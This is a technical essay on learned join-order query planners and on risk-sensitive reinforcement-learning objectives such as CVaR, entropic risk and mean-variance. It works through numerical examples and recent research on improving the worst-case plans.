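|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5b | 5 | 2.54 s | 0.52 s | 4.9 |
| 19d | 10 | 6.59 s | 2.04 s | 3.2 |
| 28b | 14 | 3.43 s | 1.83 s | 1.9 |

One of the agent's largest improvements was on query 5b, which looks for American films on VHS by searching for pieces of text in a notes column. The number of rows such a search will return is very hard to estimate. The agent tried running that search first, and the query ran much faster.

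Even here, the standard plan was only about five times slower than the agent's. When Leis and colleagues tested PostgreSQL in 2015, about one query in 20 took more than 100 times as long as it did with exact row counts. The two figures come from different systems and comparisons, and a better join order than the agent's may exist. But Databricks filters out rows during execution once it knows they can't match, which reduces the harm from a bad join order. A learned planner with the weaknesses seen in JoinGym might therefore slow queries less on such a system than its row counts suggest.

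### Is "heavy-tailed" the right word for running times?

The studies of running databases clearly support the weaker claim that learned planners can be competitive overall and still choose very slow plans for some queries. Lehmann and colleagues observed repeated timeouts with Neo, Balsa and LEON, and one 24-fold slowdown with Bao after the data changed. Moderate slowdowns were far more common, and they may be the main problem for the most cautious methods.

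Calling performance "heavy-tailed" is a stronger claim, about how often extreme values occur and how much of the average they account for. JoinGym can support it with exact costs for 660 test queries, where the worst 5 per cent account for over 99.7 per cent of the best planner's mean. The running-time studies report timeouts, counts of slower queries or total times, which don't allow a comparable calculation. Timeouts also cut off the longest running times, which would affect that calculation most.

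Suppose 99 queries take one second each under a learned planner and the hundredth would take 330,000 seconds if allowed to finish. The mean would be about 3,300 seconds. If queries are stopped after 450 seconds, the measured mean is 5.5 seconds, and the worst query's share of the total falls from 99.97 per cent to 82 per cent. A time limit can therefore hide a very heavy tail, but the measurements would be the same if the hundredth query had needed only 451 seconds.

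These comparisons may be out of date, because Lehmann and colleagues, Lee and colleagues and DARELab all used PostgreSQL 12.5, which dates from 2020. According to the PostgreSQL wiki's *Pgconfdev2026 Feedback-based Query Optimization* (2026), Tomas Vondra, who works on PostgreSQL, said at a developers' conference that year that many research papers are less useful because they use very old versions. A newer version could change both the baseline and the plans that a learned planner produces by steering PostgreSQL's own planner.

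A better test would run several thousand queries, have the learned planner plan each one several times, and report every running time next to the existing planner's. For plans that hit the timeout, researchers could count the rows in each intermediate result, as Wang and colleagues did for JoinGym. That would help distinguish a plan that needed ten more seconds from one that needed four more days.

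## What does a risk-sensitive objective ask for?

Wang and colleagues recommended CVaR as a training objective because it "would ensure better tail performance". They noted that earlier work on CVaR in reinforcement learning had focused on noisy versions of games and simulated robots, where the same action can turn out well or badly. In JoinGym, a given plan for a given query always receives the same reward, so it is less clear which outcomes belong to the tail, or how training on them would differ from training on the average.

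### Four ways to penalise bad outcomes

Suppose a planner must follow one of two rules for 100 queries. Rule A has a cost multiple of 1 on 99 queries and 1,000 on the last one. Rule B has a cost multiple of 20 on every query. Rule A's mean is (99 + 1,000) / 100 = 10.99 and rule B's is 20, so a risk-neutral planner would choose rule A.

A risk measure turns a distribution of costs into one number. *A Reductions Approach to Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2024) treats mean-variance, entropic risk and CVaR as members of one family. Its formulas are for rewards, so the signs are reversed below, where X is the cost and a lower score is better.

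- Mean-variance is E[X] + c·Var(X), with c > 0. It penalises any spread around the mean, including costs far below it.
- Entropic risk is (1/β) ln E[exp(βX)], with β > 0. Because of the exponential, each extra unit of cost counts for more than the one before.
- Value at risk (VaR) at 5% is the smallest t for which P(X ≤ t) ≥ 0.95, which is the p95. It penalises a high threshold but not the size of the costs beyond it.
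- CVaR at 5% is the minimum over t of t + E[max(X − t, 0)] / 0.05. It penalises only the worst 5 per cent of outcomes, in proportion to their size.

| Measure | Rule A | Rule B | Better rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 10.99 | 20 | A |
| Mean-variance, c = 0.01 | 109.8 | 20 | B |
| Entropic risk, β = 0.01 | 540 | 20 | B |
| VaR at 5% | 1 | 20 | A |
| CVaR at 5% | 200.8 | 20 | B |

Minimising VaR at 5% gives no protection against disasters that are rarer than one query in 20.

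Mean-variance has a different flaw: it can give a rule a worse score for having lower costs. With c = 1, rule A scores about 9,891, while a rule with a cost of 1,000 on every query gets a better score of 1,000 because its costs don't vary. Yet rule A's cost is never higher, and it is a thousand times lower on 99 queries. A measure is monotone if lowering some costs without raising any others can never worsen the score, so plain mean-variance is not monotone. Wang, Liang and colleagues use a modified version that restores monotonicity by not penalising very low costs.

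Entropic risk is close to the mean when β is tiny and approaches the maximum as β grows. For rule A, it passes 20 at a β of about 0.0012 and reaches 954 at 0.1. Entropic risk is infinite for any distribution that is heavy-tailed in the strict mathematical sense. It is finite on a finite benchmark, but a single query can determine it. With 660 queries and β = 0.01, it is at most 650 below the highest cost, a negligible gap if that cost is in the millions.

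The definition of CVaR matters when many queries have the same cost. *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Mulumudi, Aminian and colleagues, 2026) first defines it as the mean of all costs at or above the VaR. For rule A the VaR is 1 and every query costs at least 1, so this definition would give the ordinary mean of 10.99. The formula with the minimum also works when costs are tied. At t = 1 it gives 1 + (0.01 × 999) / 0.05 = 200.8, the average cost of the worst five queries.

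Multiplying every running time by 1,000 also multiplies CVaR by 1,000, so switching from seconds to milliseconds can't change which rule has the lower score. With mean-variance or entropic risk, the same switch could change which rule scores lower unless someone also adjusted c or β.

CVaR's main weakness is that it ignores everything outside the tail. A rule that costs 20 on five queries and 1 on the other 95 has the same CVaR as rule B, although it is far better. A weighted average of the mean and CVaR avoids this, and Wang, Liang and colleagues suggest that it may be more relevant in practice. Even a 5 per cent weight on CVaR would favour rule B over rule A, which would score 0.95 × 10.99 + 0.05 × 200.8 ≈ 20.5. *Beyond CVaR* (Moghimi and Ku, 2025) uses a broader class, spectral risk measures, which give every quantile its own weight and never weight a better outcome more heavily than a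 worse one. Any such measure is a mixture of CVaRs at different tail levels.

The scale of the costs can matter as much as the choice of risk measure. Capping costs at 100 lowers rule A's CVaR from 200.8 to (4 + 100) / 5 = 20.8, which almost eliminates the preference for rule B. Taking logarithms reverses the preference, because the CVaR of the natural logarithm of the cost is ln 1,000 / 5 ≈ 1.4 for rule A and ln 20 ≈ 3.0 for rule B. A planner trained on the CVaR of capped or log-transformed costs could therefore still accept rare, very high costs.

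### Risk across queries and risk within one query

Using CVaR also requires deciding which outcomes to pool. *Conditionally Risk-Averse Contextual Bandits* (Farsang, Mineiro and Zhang, 2022) studies learners that receive a context, take one action and observe its outcome. Marginal risk pools the outcomes from all contexts and applies the risk measure once. Conditional risk applies the measure to each context separately and adds up or averages the results.

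Suppose a database runs a report query and a lookup query 100 times each. The report always takes 50 units of time. The lookup takes 1 unit on 95 runs and 40 on the other five.

| | CVaR at 5% now | If the lookup always cost 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Report | 50 | 50 |
| Lookup | 40 | 1 |
| Average of the two (conditional) | 45 | 25.5 |
| All 200 runs together (marginal) | 50 | 50 |

The ten worst runs all belong to the report, so marginal CVaR gives a planner no reason to fix the lookup.

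In JoinGym, the meaning of conditional risk depends on what counts as the context. If the context is the full query, nothing varies within it, so each query's CVaR is its cost. Minimising the average CVaR over queries would then be the same as risk-neutral training. If the context is the query encoding, the variation comes from queries that look identical to the policy but have different data behind them. On a live database, the same query's performance can also vary between runs because the load, the data or the chosen plan has changed.

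Mandi, Berden and colleagues (2026) prove in *Risk-Averse Decision-Focused Learning* that average conditional CVaR is never higher than marginal CVaR. Marginal CVaR uses a single threshold t for all contexts, while conditional CVaR uses the best threshold for each context, which cannot raise the average. A low marginal CVaR therefore guarantees a low average conditional CVaR, but the converse is false. Each query under Rule A has a fixed cost, so the rule's average conditional CVaR is 10.99, but its marginal CVaR is 200.8. Rule A is thus a counterexample to the claim by Farsang and colleagues that average conditional risk is an upper bound on marginal risk for a broad class of measures that includes CVaR.

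Farsang and colleagues recommend conditional risk for service guarantees in which the contexts are customers, because a provider shouldn't make one customer's service worse to improve another's. A database customer usually runs many different queries and cares about the worst of them, so the natural measure is the CVaR over all of one customer's queries and runs. This measure is conditional on the customer but marginal over the queries. Averaging it over customers could still hide one who gets terrible service, so a real guarantee would need a limit for each customer.

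JoinGym has no customers, and few of its queries are likely to share the same encoding. When an encoding has only one cost, we can't measure the tail within it without modelling what the encoding leaves out. Mandi and colleagues face the same difficulty because their training data contains only one outcome per context. They minimise the marginal tail, which they consider the right measure for someone who faces a stream of different problems.

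### A tail of what?

Which queries fall in the tail can depend on whether we measure running time, cost multiple or regret, which is the cost of the chosen plan minus the cost of the best one. The three invented queries below show this.

| Query | Best plan | Chosen plan | Cost multiple | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup | 0.01 s | 5 s | 500 | 4.99 s |
| Search | 60 s | 600 s | 10 | 540 s |
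| Monthly report | 3,600 s | 3,600 s | 1 | 0 s |

The report has the longest running time, but no planner could shorten it. The lookup has the highest cost multiple, although its bad plan wastes only five seconds. The search has the highest regret.

A risk-neutral planner makes the same choices whether it minimizes running time or regret, because average regret is the average running time minus the average time of the best plans, which doesn't depend on the planner's choices. With CVaR, the two objectives can favor different choices, as Mandi and colleagues illustrate with two routes. Route A always takes 30 minutes. Route B′ takes 40 minutes on nine days out of ten and 5 minutes on the tenth, when a fast tunnel is open. If CVaR is taken over the worst 10% of days, route A is better on running time (30 minutes against 40), but route B′ is better on regret (10 minutes against 25).

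| CVaR at 10% | Route A | Route B′ |
|---|---|---|
| Travel time | 30 min | 40 min |
| Regret | 25 min | 10 min |

Route A is better if we measure travel time, because it never takes longer than 30 minutes, but route B′ is better if we measure regret, because a driver on route A loses 25 minutes whenever the tunnel is open.

In a database, a CVaR of running time would concentrate training on queries that are slow under every plan. That makes sense if users have a hard deadline, but it is a poor way to find the planner's mistakes. Regret in seconds is a closer measure of the harm the planner causes. JoinGym's reward, before the cap, is based on regret divided by the cost of the best plan. On that scale, the lookup scores 499 and the search scores 9, so the lookup counts about 55 times as much, even though the search wastes over a hundred times as many seconds.

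On a live database, nobody knows how long the best plan would take, so the existing planner's running time can be used instead. Regret then becomes the slowdown users would notice. Farsang and colleagues did something similar with data from a Microsoft query system, measuring the fractional change from the default configuration.

A risk-sensitive objective can measure risk over a whole plan or at each step. Wang, Liang and colleagues apply the risk measure once, to the total cost, and call this static risk. Iterated risk applies the measure again at every step to the costs still to come. Suppose that one of 400 queries has a cost of 1,000, the others have a cost of 1, and the first join sorts the queries into 20 equal groups. Static CVaR at 5% averages the worst 20 queries, which gives about 51. Iterated CVaR takes the worst query in each group and then the worst of the 20 groups, so it measures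 the worst 5% of the worst 5% and gives 1,000. Static risk is easier to interpret here because users wait for the whole query.

### When the best plan for every query is within reach

Rules A and B conflict only because the planner has to use the same rule for all 100 queries. If it could identify the last query, it could use rule B's plan for that query and rule A's plans for the other 99. The combined rule would cost 1 on 99 queries and 20 on one. Its mean would be 1.19 and its CVaR 4.8, better than either original rule on both measures.

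*Minimization Interchange Theorem on Posets* (Chancelier, De Lara and Tran, 2021) proves a general version of this. In query-planning terms, suppose that for any two rules, a third does at least as well as both on every query. Then, under mild technical conditions, finding the lowest possible cost for each query separately also gives the lowest possible value of any monotone measure, such as the mean, VaR, CVaR or entropic risk. The argument is simple for JoinGym because it has finitely many queries and plans. No rule can have a lower mean or CVaR than one that picks the lowest-cost plan for every query.

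With cost multiples, a planner that achieves the lowest possible mean also achieves the lowest possible CVaR, and vice versa. No multiple can be below 1, so a CVaR of 1 requires every plan to be optimal, which makes the mean 1 too. With running times, a planner could minimise CVaR and still choose poor plans for short queries that never enter the tail.

Minimising the mean and minimising CVaR can lead to different planners only if the planner lacks information or can't represent the best rule. Arguably, real planners always have incomplete information, as JoinGym's policies do.

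But limited information is not enough by itself to make the two objectives differ. Mandi and colleagues compared training on average and on tail regret in several problems where a model must predict costs before choosing. One was finding the shortest path through a five-by-five grid. In a modified version, some costs were multiplied by 0.1 with probability 0.8 and by 3 with probability 0.2. These parts of the grid had lower costs on average but occasionally very high ones, and nothing in the model's inputs indicated when. The other problem in the table is the knapsack problem, where the goal is to choose the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. The figures are the CVaR of regret for the worst 10 per cent of test cases.

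| Problem | Predict costs accurately | Minimise average regret | Minimise tail regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest path, standard | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Shortest path, modified | 5.36 | 11.04 | 4.99 |
| Knapsack, standard | 2.30 | 1.61 | 1.61 |
| Knapsack, modified | 10.73 | 20.54 | 8.18 |

The costs in the standard data were uncertain too, but they all varied in a similar way, so the choices that were best on average were also safe. Training on the tail made a difference only when some options had low average costs but were occasionally terrible. Even then, much of the improvement didn't require a tail objective. On the modified shortest-path problem, predicting costs accurately did almost as well, and the difference was smaller than the variation between runs. The results tables don't include average regret, so they don't show how much worse the safer choices did on ordinary cases.

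Another difficulty is that a risk-sensitive objective can only give extra weight to disasters that occur in training. For bushy plans, DQN with prioritised replay had already learned to avoid nearly all disasters on its training queries. Weighting the few that remained more heavily would do little to prevent disasters that appear only on new queries, unless the planner also learned to be cautious when the encoding leaves the cost uncertain.

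### When a few disasters supply nearly all of the mean

In JoinGym, the worst 5 per cent of queries account for nearly all of the mean cost, so the mean is almost exactly 0.05 times CVaR. For TD3 with prioritised replay, halving the costs of the worst 33 test queries would lower the mean by about 9,000, while halving all the other costs would lower it by less than 23. If a planner trained on uncapped costs had a similar tail on its training queries, minimising the mean would already target the worst queries.

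*Boosted CVaR Classification* (2021) proves a related result for classifiers, where a correct answer has a loss of 0 and a wrong one has a loss of 1. Among deterministic classifiers, one with the lowest average error also has the lowest CVaR. This is because all errors are equally bad, so CVaR at 5% is the error rate divided by 0.05, up to a maximum of 1. The result need not hold for randomised classifiers, but randomising is less attractive for a query planner. Choosing at random between a good plan and a disastrous one gives a lower expected loss than always choosing the disastrous one, but the database would still sometimes run the disastrous plan.

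The two objectives favour different rules only when the disaster is of intermediate size. If rule A's last query costs M instead of 1,000, rule A has the lower mean when M is below 1,901 but the lower CVaR only when M is below 96. Between those values, a risk-neutral planner would choose rule A and one that minimises CVaR would choose rule B. Above 1,901, both would choose rule B. The exact range depends on how rare the disaster is and what the safer rule costs, but the upper limit is about 20 times the lower one because the tail level is 5 per cent.

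JoinGym's worst plans, with cost multiples in the hundreds of thousands, would be well above the range in this example. CVaR could become more useful once training had removed those plans. A planner whose worst plans cost a few hundred times the optimum might have an excellent average and still be unacceptable to the users who get those plans.

A stronger reply is that JoinGym caps the cost of each join, so its planners did not train on the uncapped mean. Suppose each plan's cost multiple were capped at 100, which is somewhat stricter than JoinGym's per-join cap. Judging by TD3's p90 of 20 and p95 of 540, the worst 5 per cent of queries would then account for between 18 and 72 per cent of the mean, instead of over 99.7 per cent, so the mean would no longer be a good substitute for CVaR.

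CVaR would restore some of the weight that the cap removes, but not the information about how bad a disastrous plan is. A planner that minimised CVaR could therefore still accept such a plan for one query in 100. Raising the cap would address the problem more directly, as long as training remained stable.

Switching to CVaR wouldn't solve the stability problem, because rare, enormous costs make CVaR hard to estimate too. Mulumudi and colleagues derive error bounds that are inversely proportional to the tail level, which gives a factor of 20 at 5%. The bounds shrink with the number of examples n as n^(−λ/(1+λ)), up to logarithmic factors, where λ is between 0 and 1 and the average of X^(1+λ) is finite. A heavier tail means a smaller λ. Halving the error bound takes about four times as much data when λ is 1, but about 2,000 times as much when λ is 0.1.

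They also prove that, with heavy tails, adding or removing a single observation can change which option has the lower CVaR in the sample, even when one option is truly better. For example, a random sample of 100 queries has a 37 per cent chance of containing none like rule A's disastrous one. In such a sample, rule A has a CVaR of 1 and looks far better than rule B, but adding one disastrous query would reverse the choice.

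Their remedy is also a cap, but it rises with the amount of data. They set it at (Kn)^(1/(1+λ)), where K is an upper bound on the average of X^(1+λ). For rule A with λ = 1, K is about 10,000. With JoinGym's 1,980 training queries as n, the cap would be about 4,450, which would leave the disastrous cost of 1,000 unchanged, whereas a cap of 100 would remove nine tenths of it.

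## How is a policy trained to improve its worst outcomes?

The worst 5 per cent of queries are not a fixed set. Whenever training changes the policy, different queries can fall in the tail, which makes CVaR awkward to minimise directly. Most methods get around this by using the definition of CVaR as a minimum, which Rockafellar and Uryasev published in 2000:

CVaR = min over b of { b + E[max(X − b, 0)] / α }

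Here X is the cost of a plan, α is the tail level, such as 0.05, and b is a threshold in the same units as the cost. The excess, max(X − b, 0), is how far the cost lies above b, or zero if it doesn't. When α is 0.05, only 5 per cent of queries have any excess at the right threshold, so dividing the average excess by α gives the average excess over those queries alone.

The right threshold b is the p95. Raising b by 1 adds 1 to the first term and lowers the second by P(X > b)/α, where α = 0.05. If 10 per cent of costs exceed b, the second term falls by 2, so a higher b is better, but if only 2 per cent exceed it, the second term falls by 0.4 and a lower b is better. The two effects balance when 5 per cent of costs exceed b.

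Once b is fixed, the formula contains only an ordinary average of the excess, which a risk-neutral algorithm can minimise. The trainer can then adjust b and repeat.

### One update from 100 queries

A policy gradient is the direction in which to change a network's weights so that its results improve fastest. Tamar, Glassner and Mannor (2014), in *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling*, worked out this direction for CVaR and used it to train a player of Tetris. For join ordering, one update would go like this:

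1. Draw 100 training queries. The policy plans each one, picking joins at random according to its current probabilities.
2. Compute the cost multiple of each plan and sort the results.
3. Set b at the p95, which is the sixth-highest cost.
4. Compute the excess X − b for the five plans above b.
5. Adjust the network so that it becomes less likely to choose those five plans, in proportion to their excess.

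In symbols, the network takes a small step against the direction

(1/5) Σ (Xᵢ − b) ∇ log π(planᵢ)

where the sum covers the five worst plans. π(plan) is the probability that the policy picks all the joins in that plan, and ∇ log π is the change in weights that would raise this probability fastest. Here is an invented batch with b = 500 and costs typical of JoinGym's tail.

| Cost multiple | Excess over b | Share of the total excess |
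|---|---|---|
| 600 | 100 | 0.02% |
| 900 | 400 | 0.1% |
| 4,000 | 3,500 | 0.8% |
| 30,000 | 29,500 | 6.8% |
| 400,000 | 399,500 | 92.3% |

The estimated CVaR is 500 + 433,000/5 = 87,100, the average of the five costs.

In an ordinary policy gradient, the trainer can subtract any constant from the costs without changing the average update. For CVaR the constant has to be b, the cost at the threshold of the worst 5 per cent. If b is 500 and the policy stops choosing a plan that costs 4,000, a plan at the threshold takes its place in the worst 5 per cent, so the tail improves by 3,500, not 4,000. Tamar and colleagues show that applying the ordinary formula to the worst samples without subtracting b can produce an arbitrarily large error.

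Even the correct version has a small bias, because b comes from the same 100 plans. The bias shrinks in proportion to 1/√N with batch size N. Tamar and colleagues prove that training still converges to a local optimum if the batches grow suitably.

### Wasted data and noisy updates

Training uses the other 95 plans only to help estimate b. According to *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), this lowers sample efficiency by a factor of 1/α, or 20 at the 5 per cent level. In a JoinGym run, fewer than three of the roughly 56 plans per training query would contribute to the updates.

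Those few plans also give a noisy training signal. In the example, one plan accounts for 92 per cent of the excess, and the next batch may contain no similar plan. Training also penalises every join in that plan equally, although a single join may have caused the poor result.

An update for the mean would have much the same problem. If it subtracted a constant of 500 from each cost, it would give the five worst plans the same relative weights as the CVaR update. Each of the other 95 plans would have at most about 1/800 of the worst plan's weight. The two updates would therefore tend to point in similar directions when costs are uncapped and as extreme as JoinGym's.

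They differ more in what they learn from good plans. If the policy happens to find a near-optimal plan for a query that it usually plans badly, the CVaR update doesn't reinforce that plan. Researchers call this blindness to success. *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization* (2024) describes another problem, vanishing gradients, and illustrates it with a random policy in a maze. If the worst outcomes all have the same cost, X − b is zero for each, so the policy doesn't change.

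*Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* addresses vanishing gradients by starting with α close to 1, which is almost risk-neutral training, and lowering it gradually. It also reduces wasted data by deliberately sampling high-risk situations. Sampling directly from the tail, if that were possible, would recover the whole lost factor of 1/α. Tamar and colleagues had already found that importance sampling improved their results significantly.

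*A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization* objects that the trainer must understand and control the environment, which is often unrealistic. This is less of a problem in query planning, because the trainer already chooses the training queries. Half of each batch could come from queries that recently had terrible plans, weighted less to correct for oversampling them.

Other methods keep every sampled run in the update. *Return Capping* (2025) limits the returns of good runs. For costs, this means counting every plan below b as if it cost b, so the policy can learn that a plan was good but not whether its cost multiple was 1 or 400. JoinGym caps the bad outcomes instead. PPO is one of the algorithms in JoinGym, and *Return Capping* also introduces a CVaR version of it. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026) adds a term for the quantiles of the return, and this term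 can use all the data.

### Weighting outcomes by rank

*Order-Grad* (Parmas, Kim and colleagues, 2026) is more general. The trainer picks a group size k and a weight for each rank in the group. For CVaR at 5%, k could be 100, with a weight of 1/5 on each of the five worst outcomes and zero on the rest. The method scores a plan by comparing groups that include it with groups that don't. A good plan gets a small positive score because it takes a place in the group that a worse plan might have taken.

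This gives an unbiased gradient for the chosen group size k, but the average over finite groups approximates CVaR rather than matching it exactly. A larger k improves the approximation but makes the gradient noisier. The extra computation takes only about a millisecond for a batch of 10,000.

Parmas and colleagues tested the CVaR version on a simulated investment problem with three risky assets and limited cash. One asset had a high return, but in 10 per cent of training episodes it suddenly lost 50 to 70 per cent of its value. After training, they raised the rate of these crashes to 35 per cent and simulated 1,280 investment histories for each method.

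| | Trained on the mean | Trained on the worst 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Average return | 14.6% | 10.7% |
| Histories that lost money | 35.3% | 0.5% |
| Histories that lost over a tenth of the starting wealth | 34.2% | 0% |
| Average share in the high-yield asset | 70.2% | 16.0% |

The tail improves greatly, while average return falls by about four percentage points. The problem suits CVaR because the crashes matter but, unlike JoinGym's worst plans, don't dominate the average. The larger experiments in *Order-Grad*, which train language models on mathematics problems, mostly put the weight on the best outcomes.

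### Why the cost so far can matter

CVaR is harder to use with Q-learning than with policy gradients, which score whole plans. Q-learning values each join separately, but CVaR depends on how far the plan's total cost exceeds a threshold. The best next join can therefore depend on the cost of the joins already chosen.

Suppose b is 100 and a planner can finish a half-built plan in two ways. The safe finish always adds 50. The risky finish adds 10 for nine queries in ten and 90 for the tenth, and the planner can't tell which kind of query it has. The table shows the average excess over b.

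| Cost so far | Safe finish | Risky finish | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0 | no difference |
| 40 | 0 | 3 | safe |
| 120 | 70 | 38 | risky |

At 40 rows, the safe finish keeps the total below the threshold. At 120 rows, the plan is already above the threshold, so every further row counts in full and the finish that adds fewer rows on average is better.

The solution is to add the remaining budget, y = b − cost so far, to the state. Each join reduces y by its cost c, and the values again follow a step-by-step rule:

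U(state, y, join) = E[ min U(next state, y − c, next join) ]

When the plan is complete, U is the excess over the budget, max(−y, 0). Bäuerle and Ott proved in 2011 that an optimal policy needs no information about the past other than the remaining budget y. The trainer solves this problem for a range of starting budgets b and picks the one that minimises b + U/α.

*Predictive CVaR Q-Learning* (Kim and Min, 2026) uses a small decision problem to show how much remembering past rewards can help. An agent receives a random first reward and then has up to two chances to choose between a safe option and a risky one with a higher average. Always choosing the risky option gives the highest mean, 5.0, but the worst 10 per cent of runs average only 1.96. The policy that maximises the average of its worst 10 per cent raises that figure to 2.50. It takes the safe option at the first choice if the first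 reward was −0.2 or less, and at the second if the total so far is 1.1 or less.

A query planner usually can't keep track of the cost so far, because it chooses the whole plan before execution, without access to the actual row counts of its joins. It also lacks the lowest possible total cost, which is the baseline for the cost multiple. Planning is then effectively a single decision based on the query encoding, so ignoring the cost so far doesn't make a CVaR policy gradient over whole plans any worse.

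An experiment could use JoinGym's simulator to supply the missing counts, but the extra information might shorten the tail whatever objective the planner is trained on, so a fair test would also give the counts to a risk-neutral planner. On a live database, only a system that can revise its plan during execution would have these counts.

### Learning the whole distribution

DQN predicts the expected return of each possible next join. Distributional reinforcement learning predicts the distribution of returns. A common version, QR-DQN, estimates a set of quantiles for each join, perhaps 100. To learn the 95th percentile of cost, it raises its estimate when the observed cost is higher and lowers it when the cost is lower, with upward steps 19 times as large as downward ones. The estimate settles where 5 per cent of costs lie above it.

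In the basic form of this rule, the size of a step doesn't depend on how far the observed cost is from the estimate, so one enormous cost can't distort the network's estimates. This also makes the network less sensitive to extreme outcomes. With 100 evenly spaced quantiles, the highest estimate is for the p99.5, so a disaster that affects one outcome in 1,000 may not show up in the learned distribution.

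Learning the distribution of returns doesn't by itself make a policy cautious. QR-DQN learns it but still chooses the action with the best mean. Moghimi and Ku explain that choosing the action with the best CVaR instead, with the same tail level applied afresh at every step, generally optimises neither the CVaR of the total return nor the iterated CVaR.

The relevant tail level changes during planning. Suppose one query in ten reaches a state from which half the outcomes are disastrous, while all other queries are safe. The worst 5 per cent of outcomes overall are then the worst half of the outcomes from that state. The planner should consider the worst 50 per cent of outcomes there and has no reason to be cautious elsewhere. If it used 5 per cent everywhere, it would be too cautious in the safe states and consider too narrow a tail in the dangerous one.

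Moghimi and Ku used a simulated trading problem to compare optimising the CVaR of the total return with applying CVaR at each step. When the goal was the average of the worst half of returns, methods that optimised the CVaR of the total scored 0.27 and 0.28, while the step-by-step method scored 0.14. For the worst fifth, the step-by-step method did slightly better than Moghimi and Ku's own method, at −0.17 against −0.21, but its overall average was lower, at 0.40 against 0.56. The step-by-step method therefore doesn't always produce a worse tail, but its results are hard to predict from the goal. Moghimi and Ku also warn that some earlier algorithms that split CVaR into separate problems for each step were wrongly claimed to be optimal.

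### Results from recent algorithms

In *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025) combine learned distributions with a record of past rewards, which they call the stock. They prove that this can get arbitrarily close to the best CVaR if the search over the stock's starting values is fine enough.

Their CVaR test used a four-by-four grid with a safe exit worth 1 and a risky exit worth 3, next to cells that subtracted 2 from the score half the time. A single trained agent went to the safe exit at a low tail level and more often to the risky one as the level rose. It sometimes scored zero, which is poor at any level, because its estimated shortfall could be zero for every action, and it then moved at random. A planner whose threshold b is too generous could make the same mistake, since it would rate all plans below b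 equally.

The team also trained an agent to reach chosen scores in the video game Pong. This worked only when they reused each recorded move with many different stock values. The same method would be easy to use in JoinGym, where a join produces the same number of rows regardless of the remaining budget.

Moghimi and Ku's own method optimises spectral risk measures, which include mixtures of the mean and CVaR. They tested it on option trading, the trading problem above, and a simulated lunar landing in gusty wind. The table gives average scores for the last two problems, and higher scores are better.

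| Training objective | Trading, mean | Trading, worst 20% | Landing, mean | Landing, worst 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean (QR-DQN) | 1.40 | −1.76 | 32.7 | −24.8 |
| CVaR at 20% | 0.56 | −0.21 | 22.3 | −13.5 |
| Half mean, half CVaR | 1.11 | −0.68 | 31.7 | −2.9 |

In the trading task, the mixture was a compromise, but in the landing task it had a better tail than training on the tail alone. Moghimi and Ku attribute this to the blindness to success of tail-only training. The landing results are uncertain because, with five training runs per method and standard deviations above 20, the gap between −24.8 and −2.9 is only about one and a half standard errors.

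Kim and Min address the sparse signal in Q-learning with a remaining budget. There, about 95 per cent of runs end with an excess of zero at the 5 per cent level, and the rest reveal theirs only at the end. Their method learns two quantities for each action: the probability that the run will end in the tail, and the expected remaining reward, counted only if it does. In terms of cost, the second quantity follows the rule

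tail cost = E[ cost of this join × probability of ending in the tail + tail cost of the remaining joins ]

so each join gets an immediate signal. The agent also explores different starting budgets, acting boldly in some runs and cautiously in others.

On the decision problem above, the method reached a CVaR of 2.45, close to the best possible 2.50. In the other test, an eight-by-ten grid with obstacles and unreliable movement, it reached −55.84, about halfway between risk-neutral training's −58.37 and the best possible −53.34. For the grid, the method first had to learn from the runs of a risk-neutral policy, because agents trained from scratch failed to find a good route.

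These experiments show that the algorithms can give up some average performance to improve the worst outcomes. But most of the problems are very small, and Kim and Min stored their values in tables instead of a neural network. The worst outcomes also weren't hundreds of thousands of times worse than the typical ones. The derivations by Kim and Min and by Tamar and colleagues both assume that exact ties have probability zero, which isn't true of row counts.

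### Removing the reward cap

None of these methods could target JoinGym's worst plans while the reward caps each join at 100 times the optimal total. If the three most expensive of the five plans in the example batch each got nearly all their cost from one huge join, all three would count as roughly 100. The plan with a cost multiple of 600 might have eight joins of 75 each, all below the cap, and still count as 600. The three worst plans could then drop out of the tail. If instead most plans in the tail had one capped join, their excesses would be nearly equal and the gradient would almost vanish. A distributional network would have the same problem, because it would learn a distribution of capped costs.

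The trainer could remove the cap and limit the size of the updates instead. In their investment test, Parmas and colleagues divide each batch's scores by the batch's standard deviation and limit the length of the gradient. The plan that costs 400,000 would keep most of the weight within its batch without causing a huge step. But a batch whose worst plan costs a million times the optimum would move the policy no further than one whose worst plan costs a thousand times the optimum. This method would still lose some information about the size of disasters, but much less than JoinGym's cap does.

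### Preparing for queries outside the training set

The larger obstacle is that a planner that produces few very bad plans in training may still produce them on new queries, as happened to DQN with prioritised replay on bushy plans. A CVaR update on that trained planner would mostly target moderately bad training plans, which might not prevent any of the disastrous plans on the test queries.

One precaution that takes little extra work is to save copies of the network during training, measure each copy's CVaR on queries it hasn't trained on, and keep the best. CVaR estimates from a set as small as JoinGym's 660 validation queries are unstable, so the chosen copy may have scored best by chance, and its performance can only be judged on a separate test set. Selection also can't improve on the best planner that training produces, and all nine JoinGym variants had a heavy tail on the test queries.

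Better sampling could make the selection more reliable. Bourigault and colleagues estimate how much each part of a process affects the uncertainty in CVaR, then sample the more influential parts more often. On CliffWalking, a small navigation problem, this reduced the mean squared error by 76 per cent compared with simulating complete runs on the same budget. In JoinGym, the parts could be the 33 query templates. If one template's queries caused three times as much variation in the estimate as another's, that template would get three times as many held-out queries.

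Distributionally robust training is meant to prepare the planner for a change in the queries it receives. It minimises the highest average cost across a set of possible workloads, including the one in the training data. Minimising CVaR is a special case. CVaR at 5% is the highest average cost that can result from changing how common each training query is, if no query becomes more than 20 times as common. With 1,980 training queries, the worst such workload consists entirely of the 99 queries with the highest cost.

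CVaR at 20% protects against outcomes becoming up to five times as common, so it suits the investment test, where crashes became 3.5 times as common after training. But changing the frequencies of training queries can't add new ones, and JoinGym's planners fail on queries that weren't in the training set.

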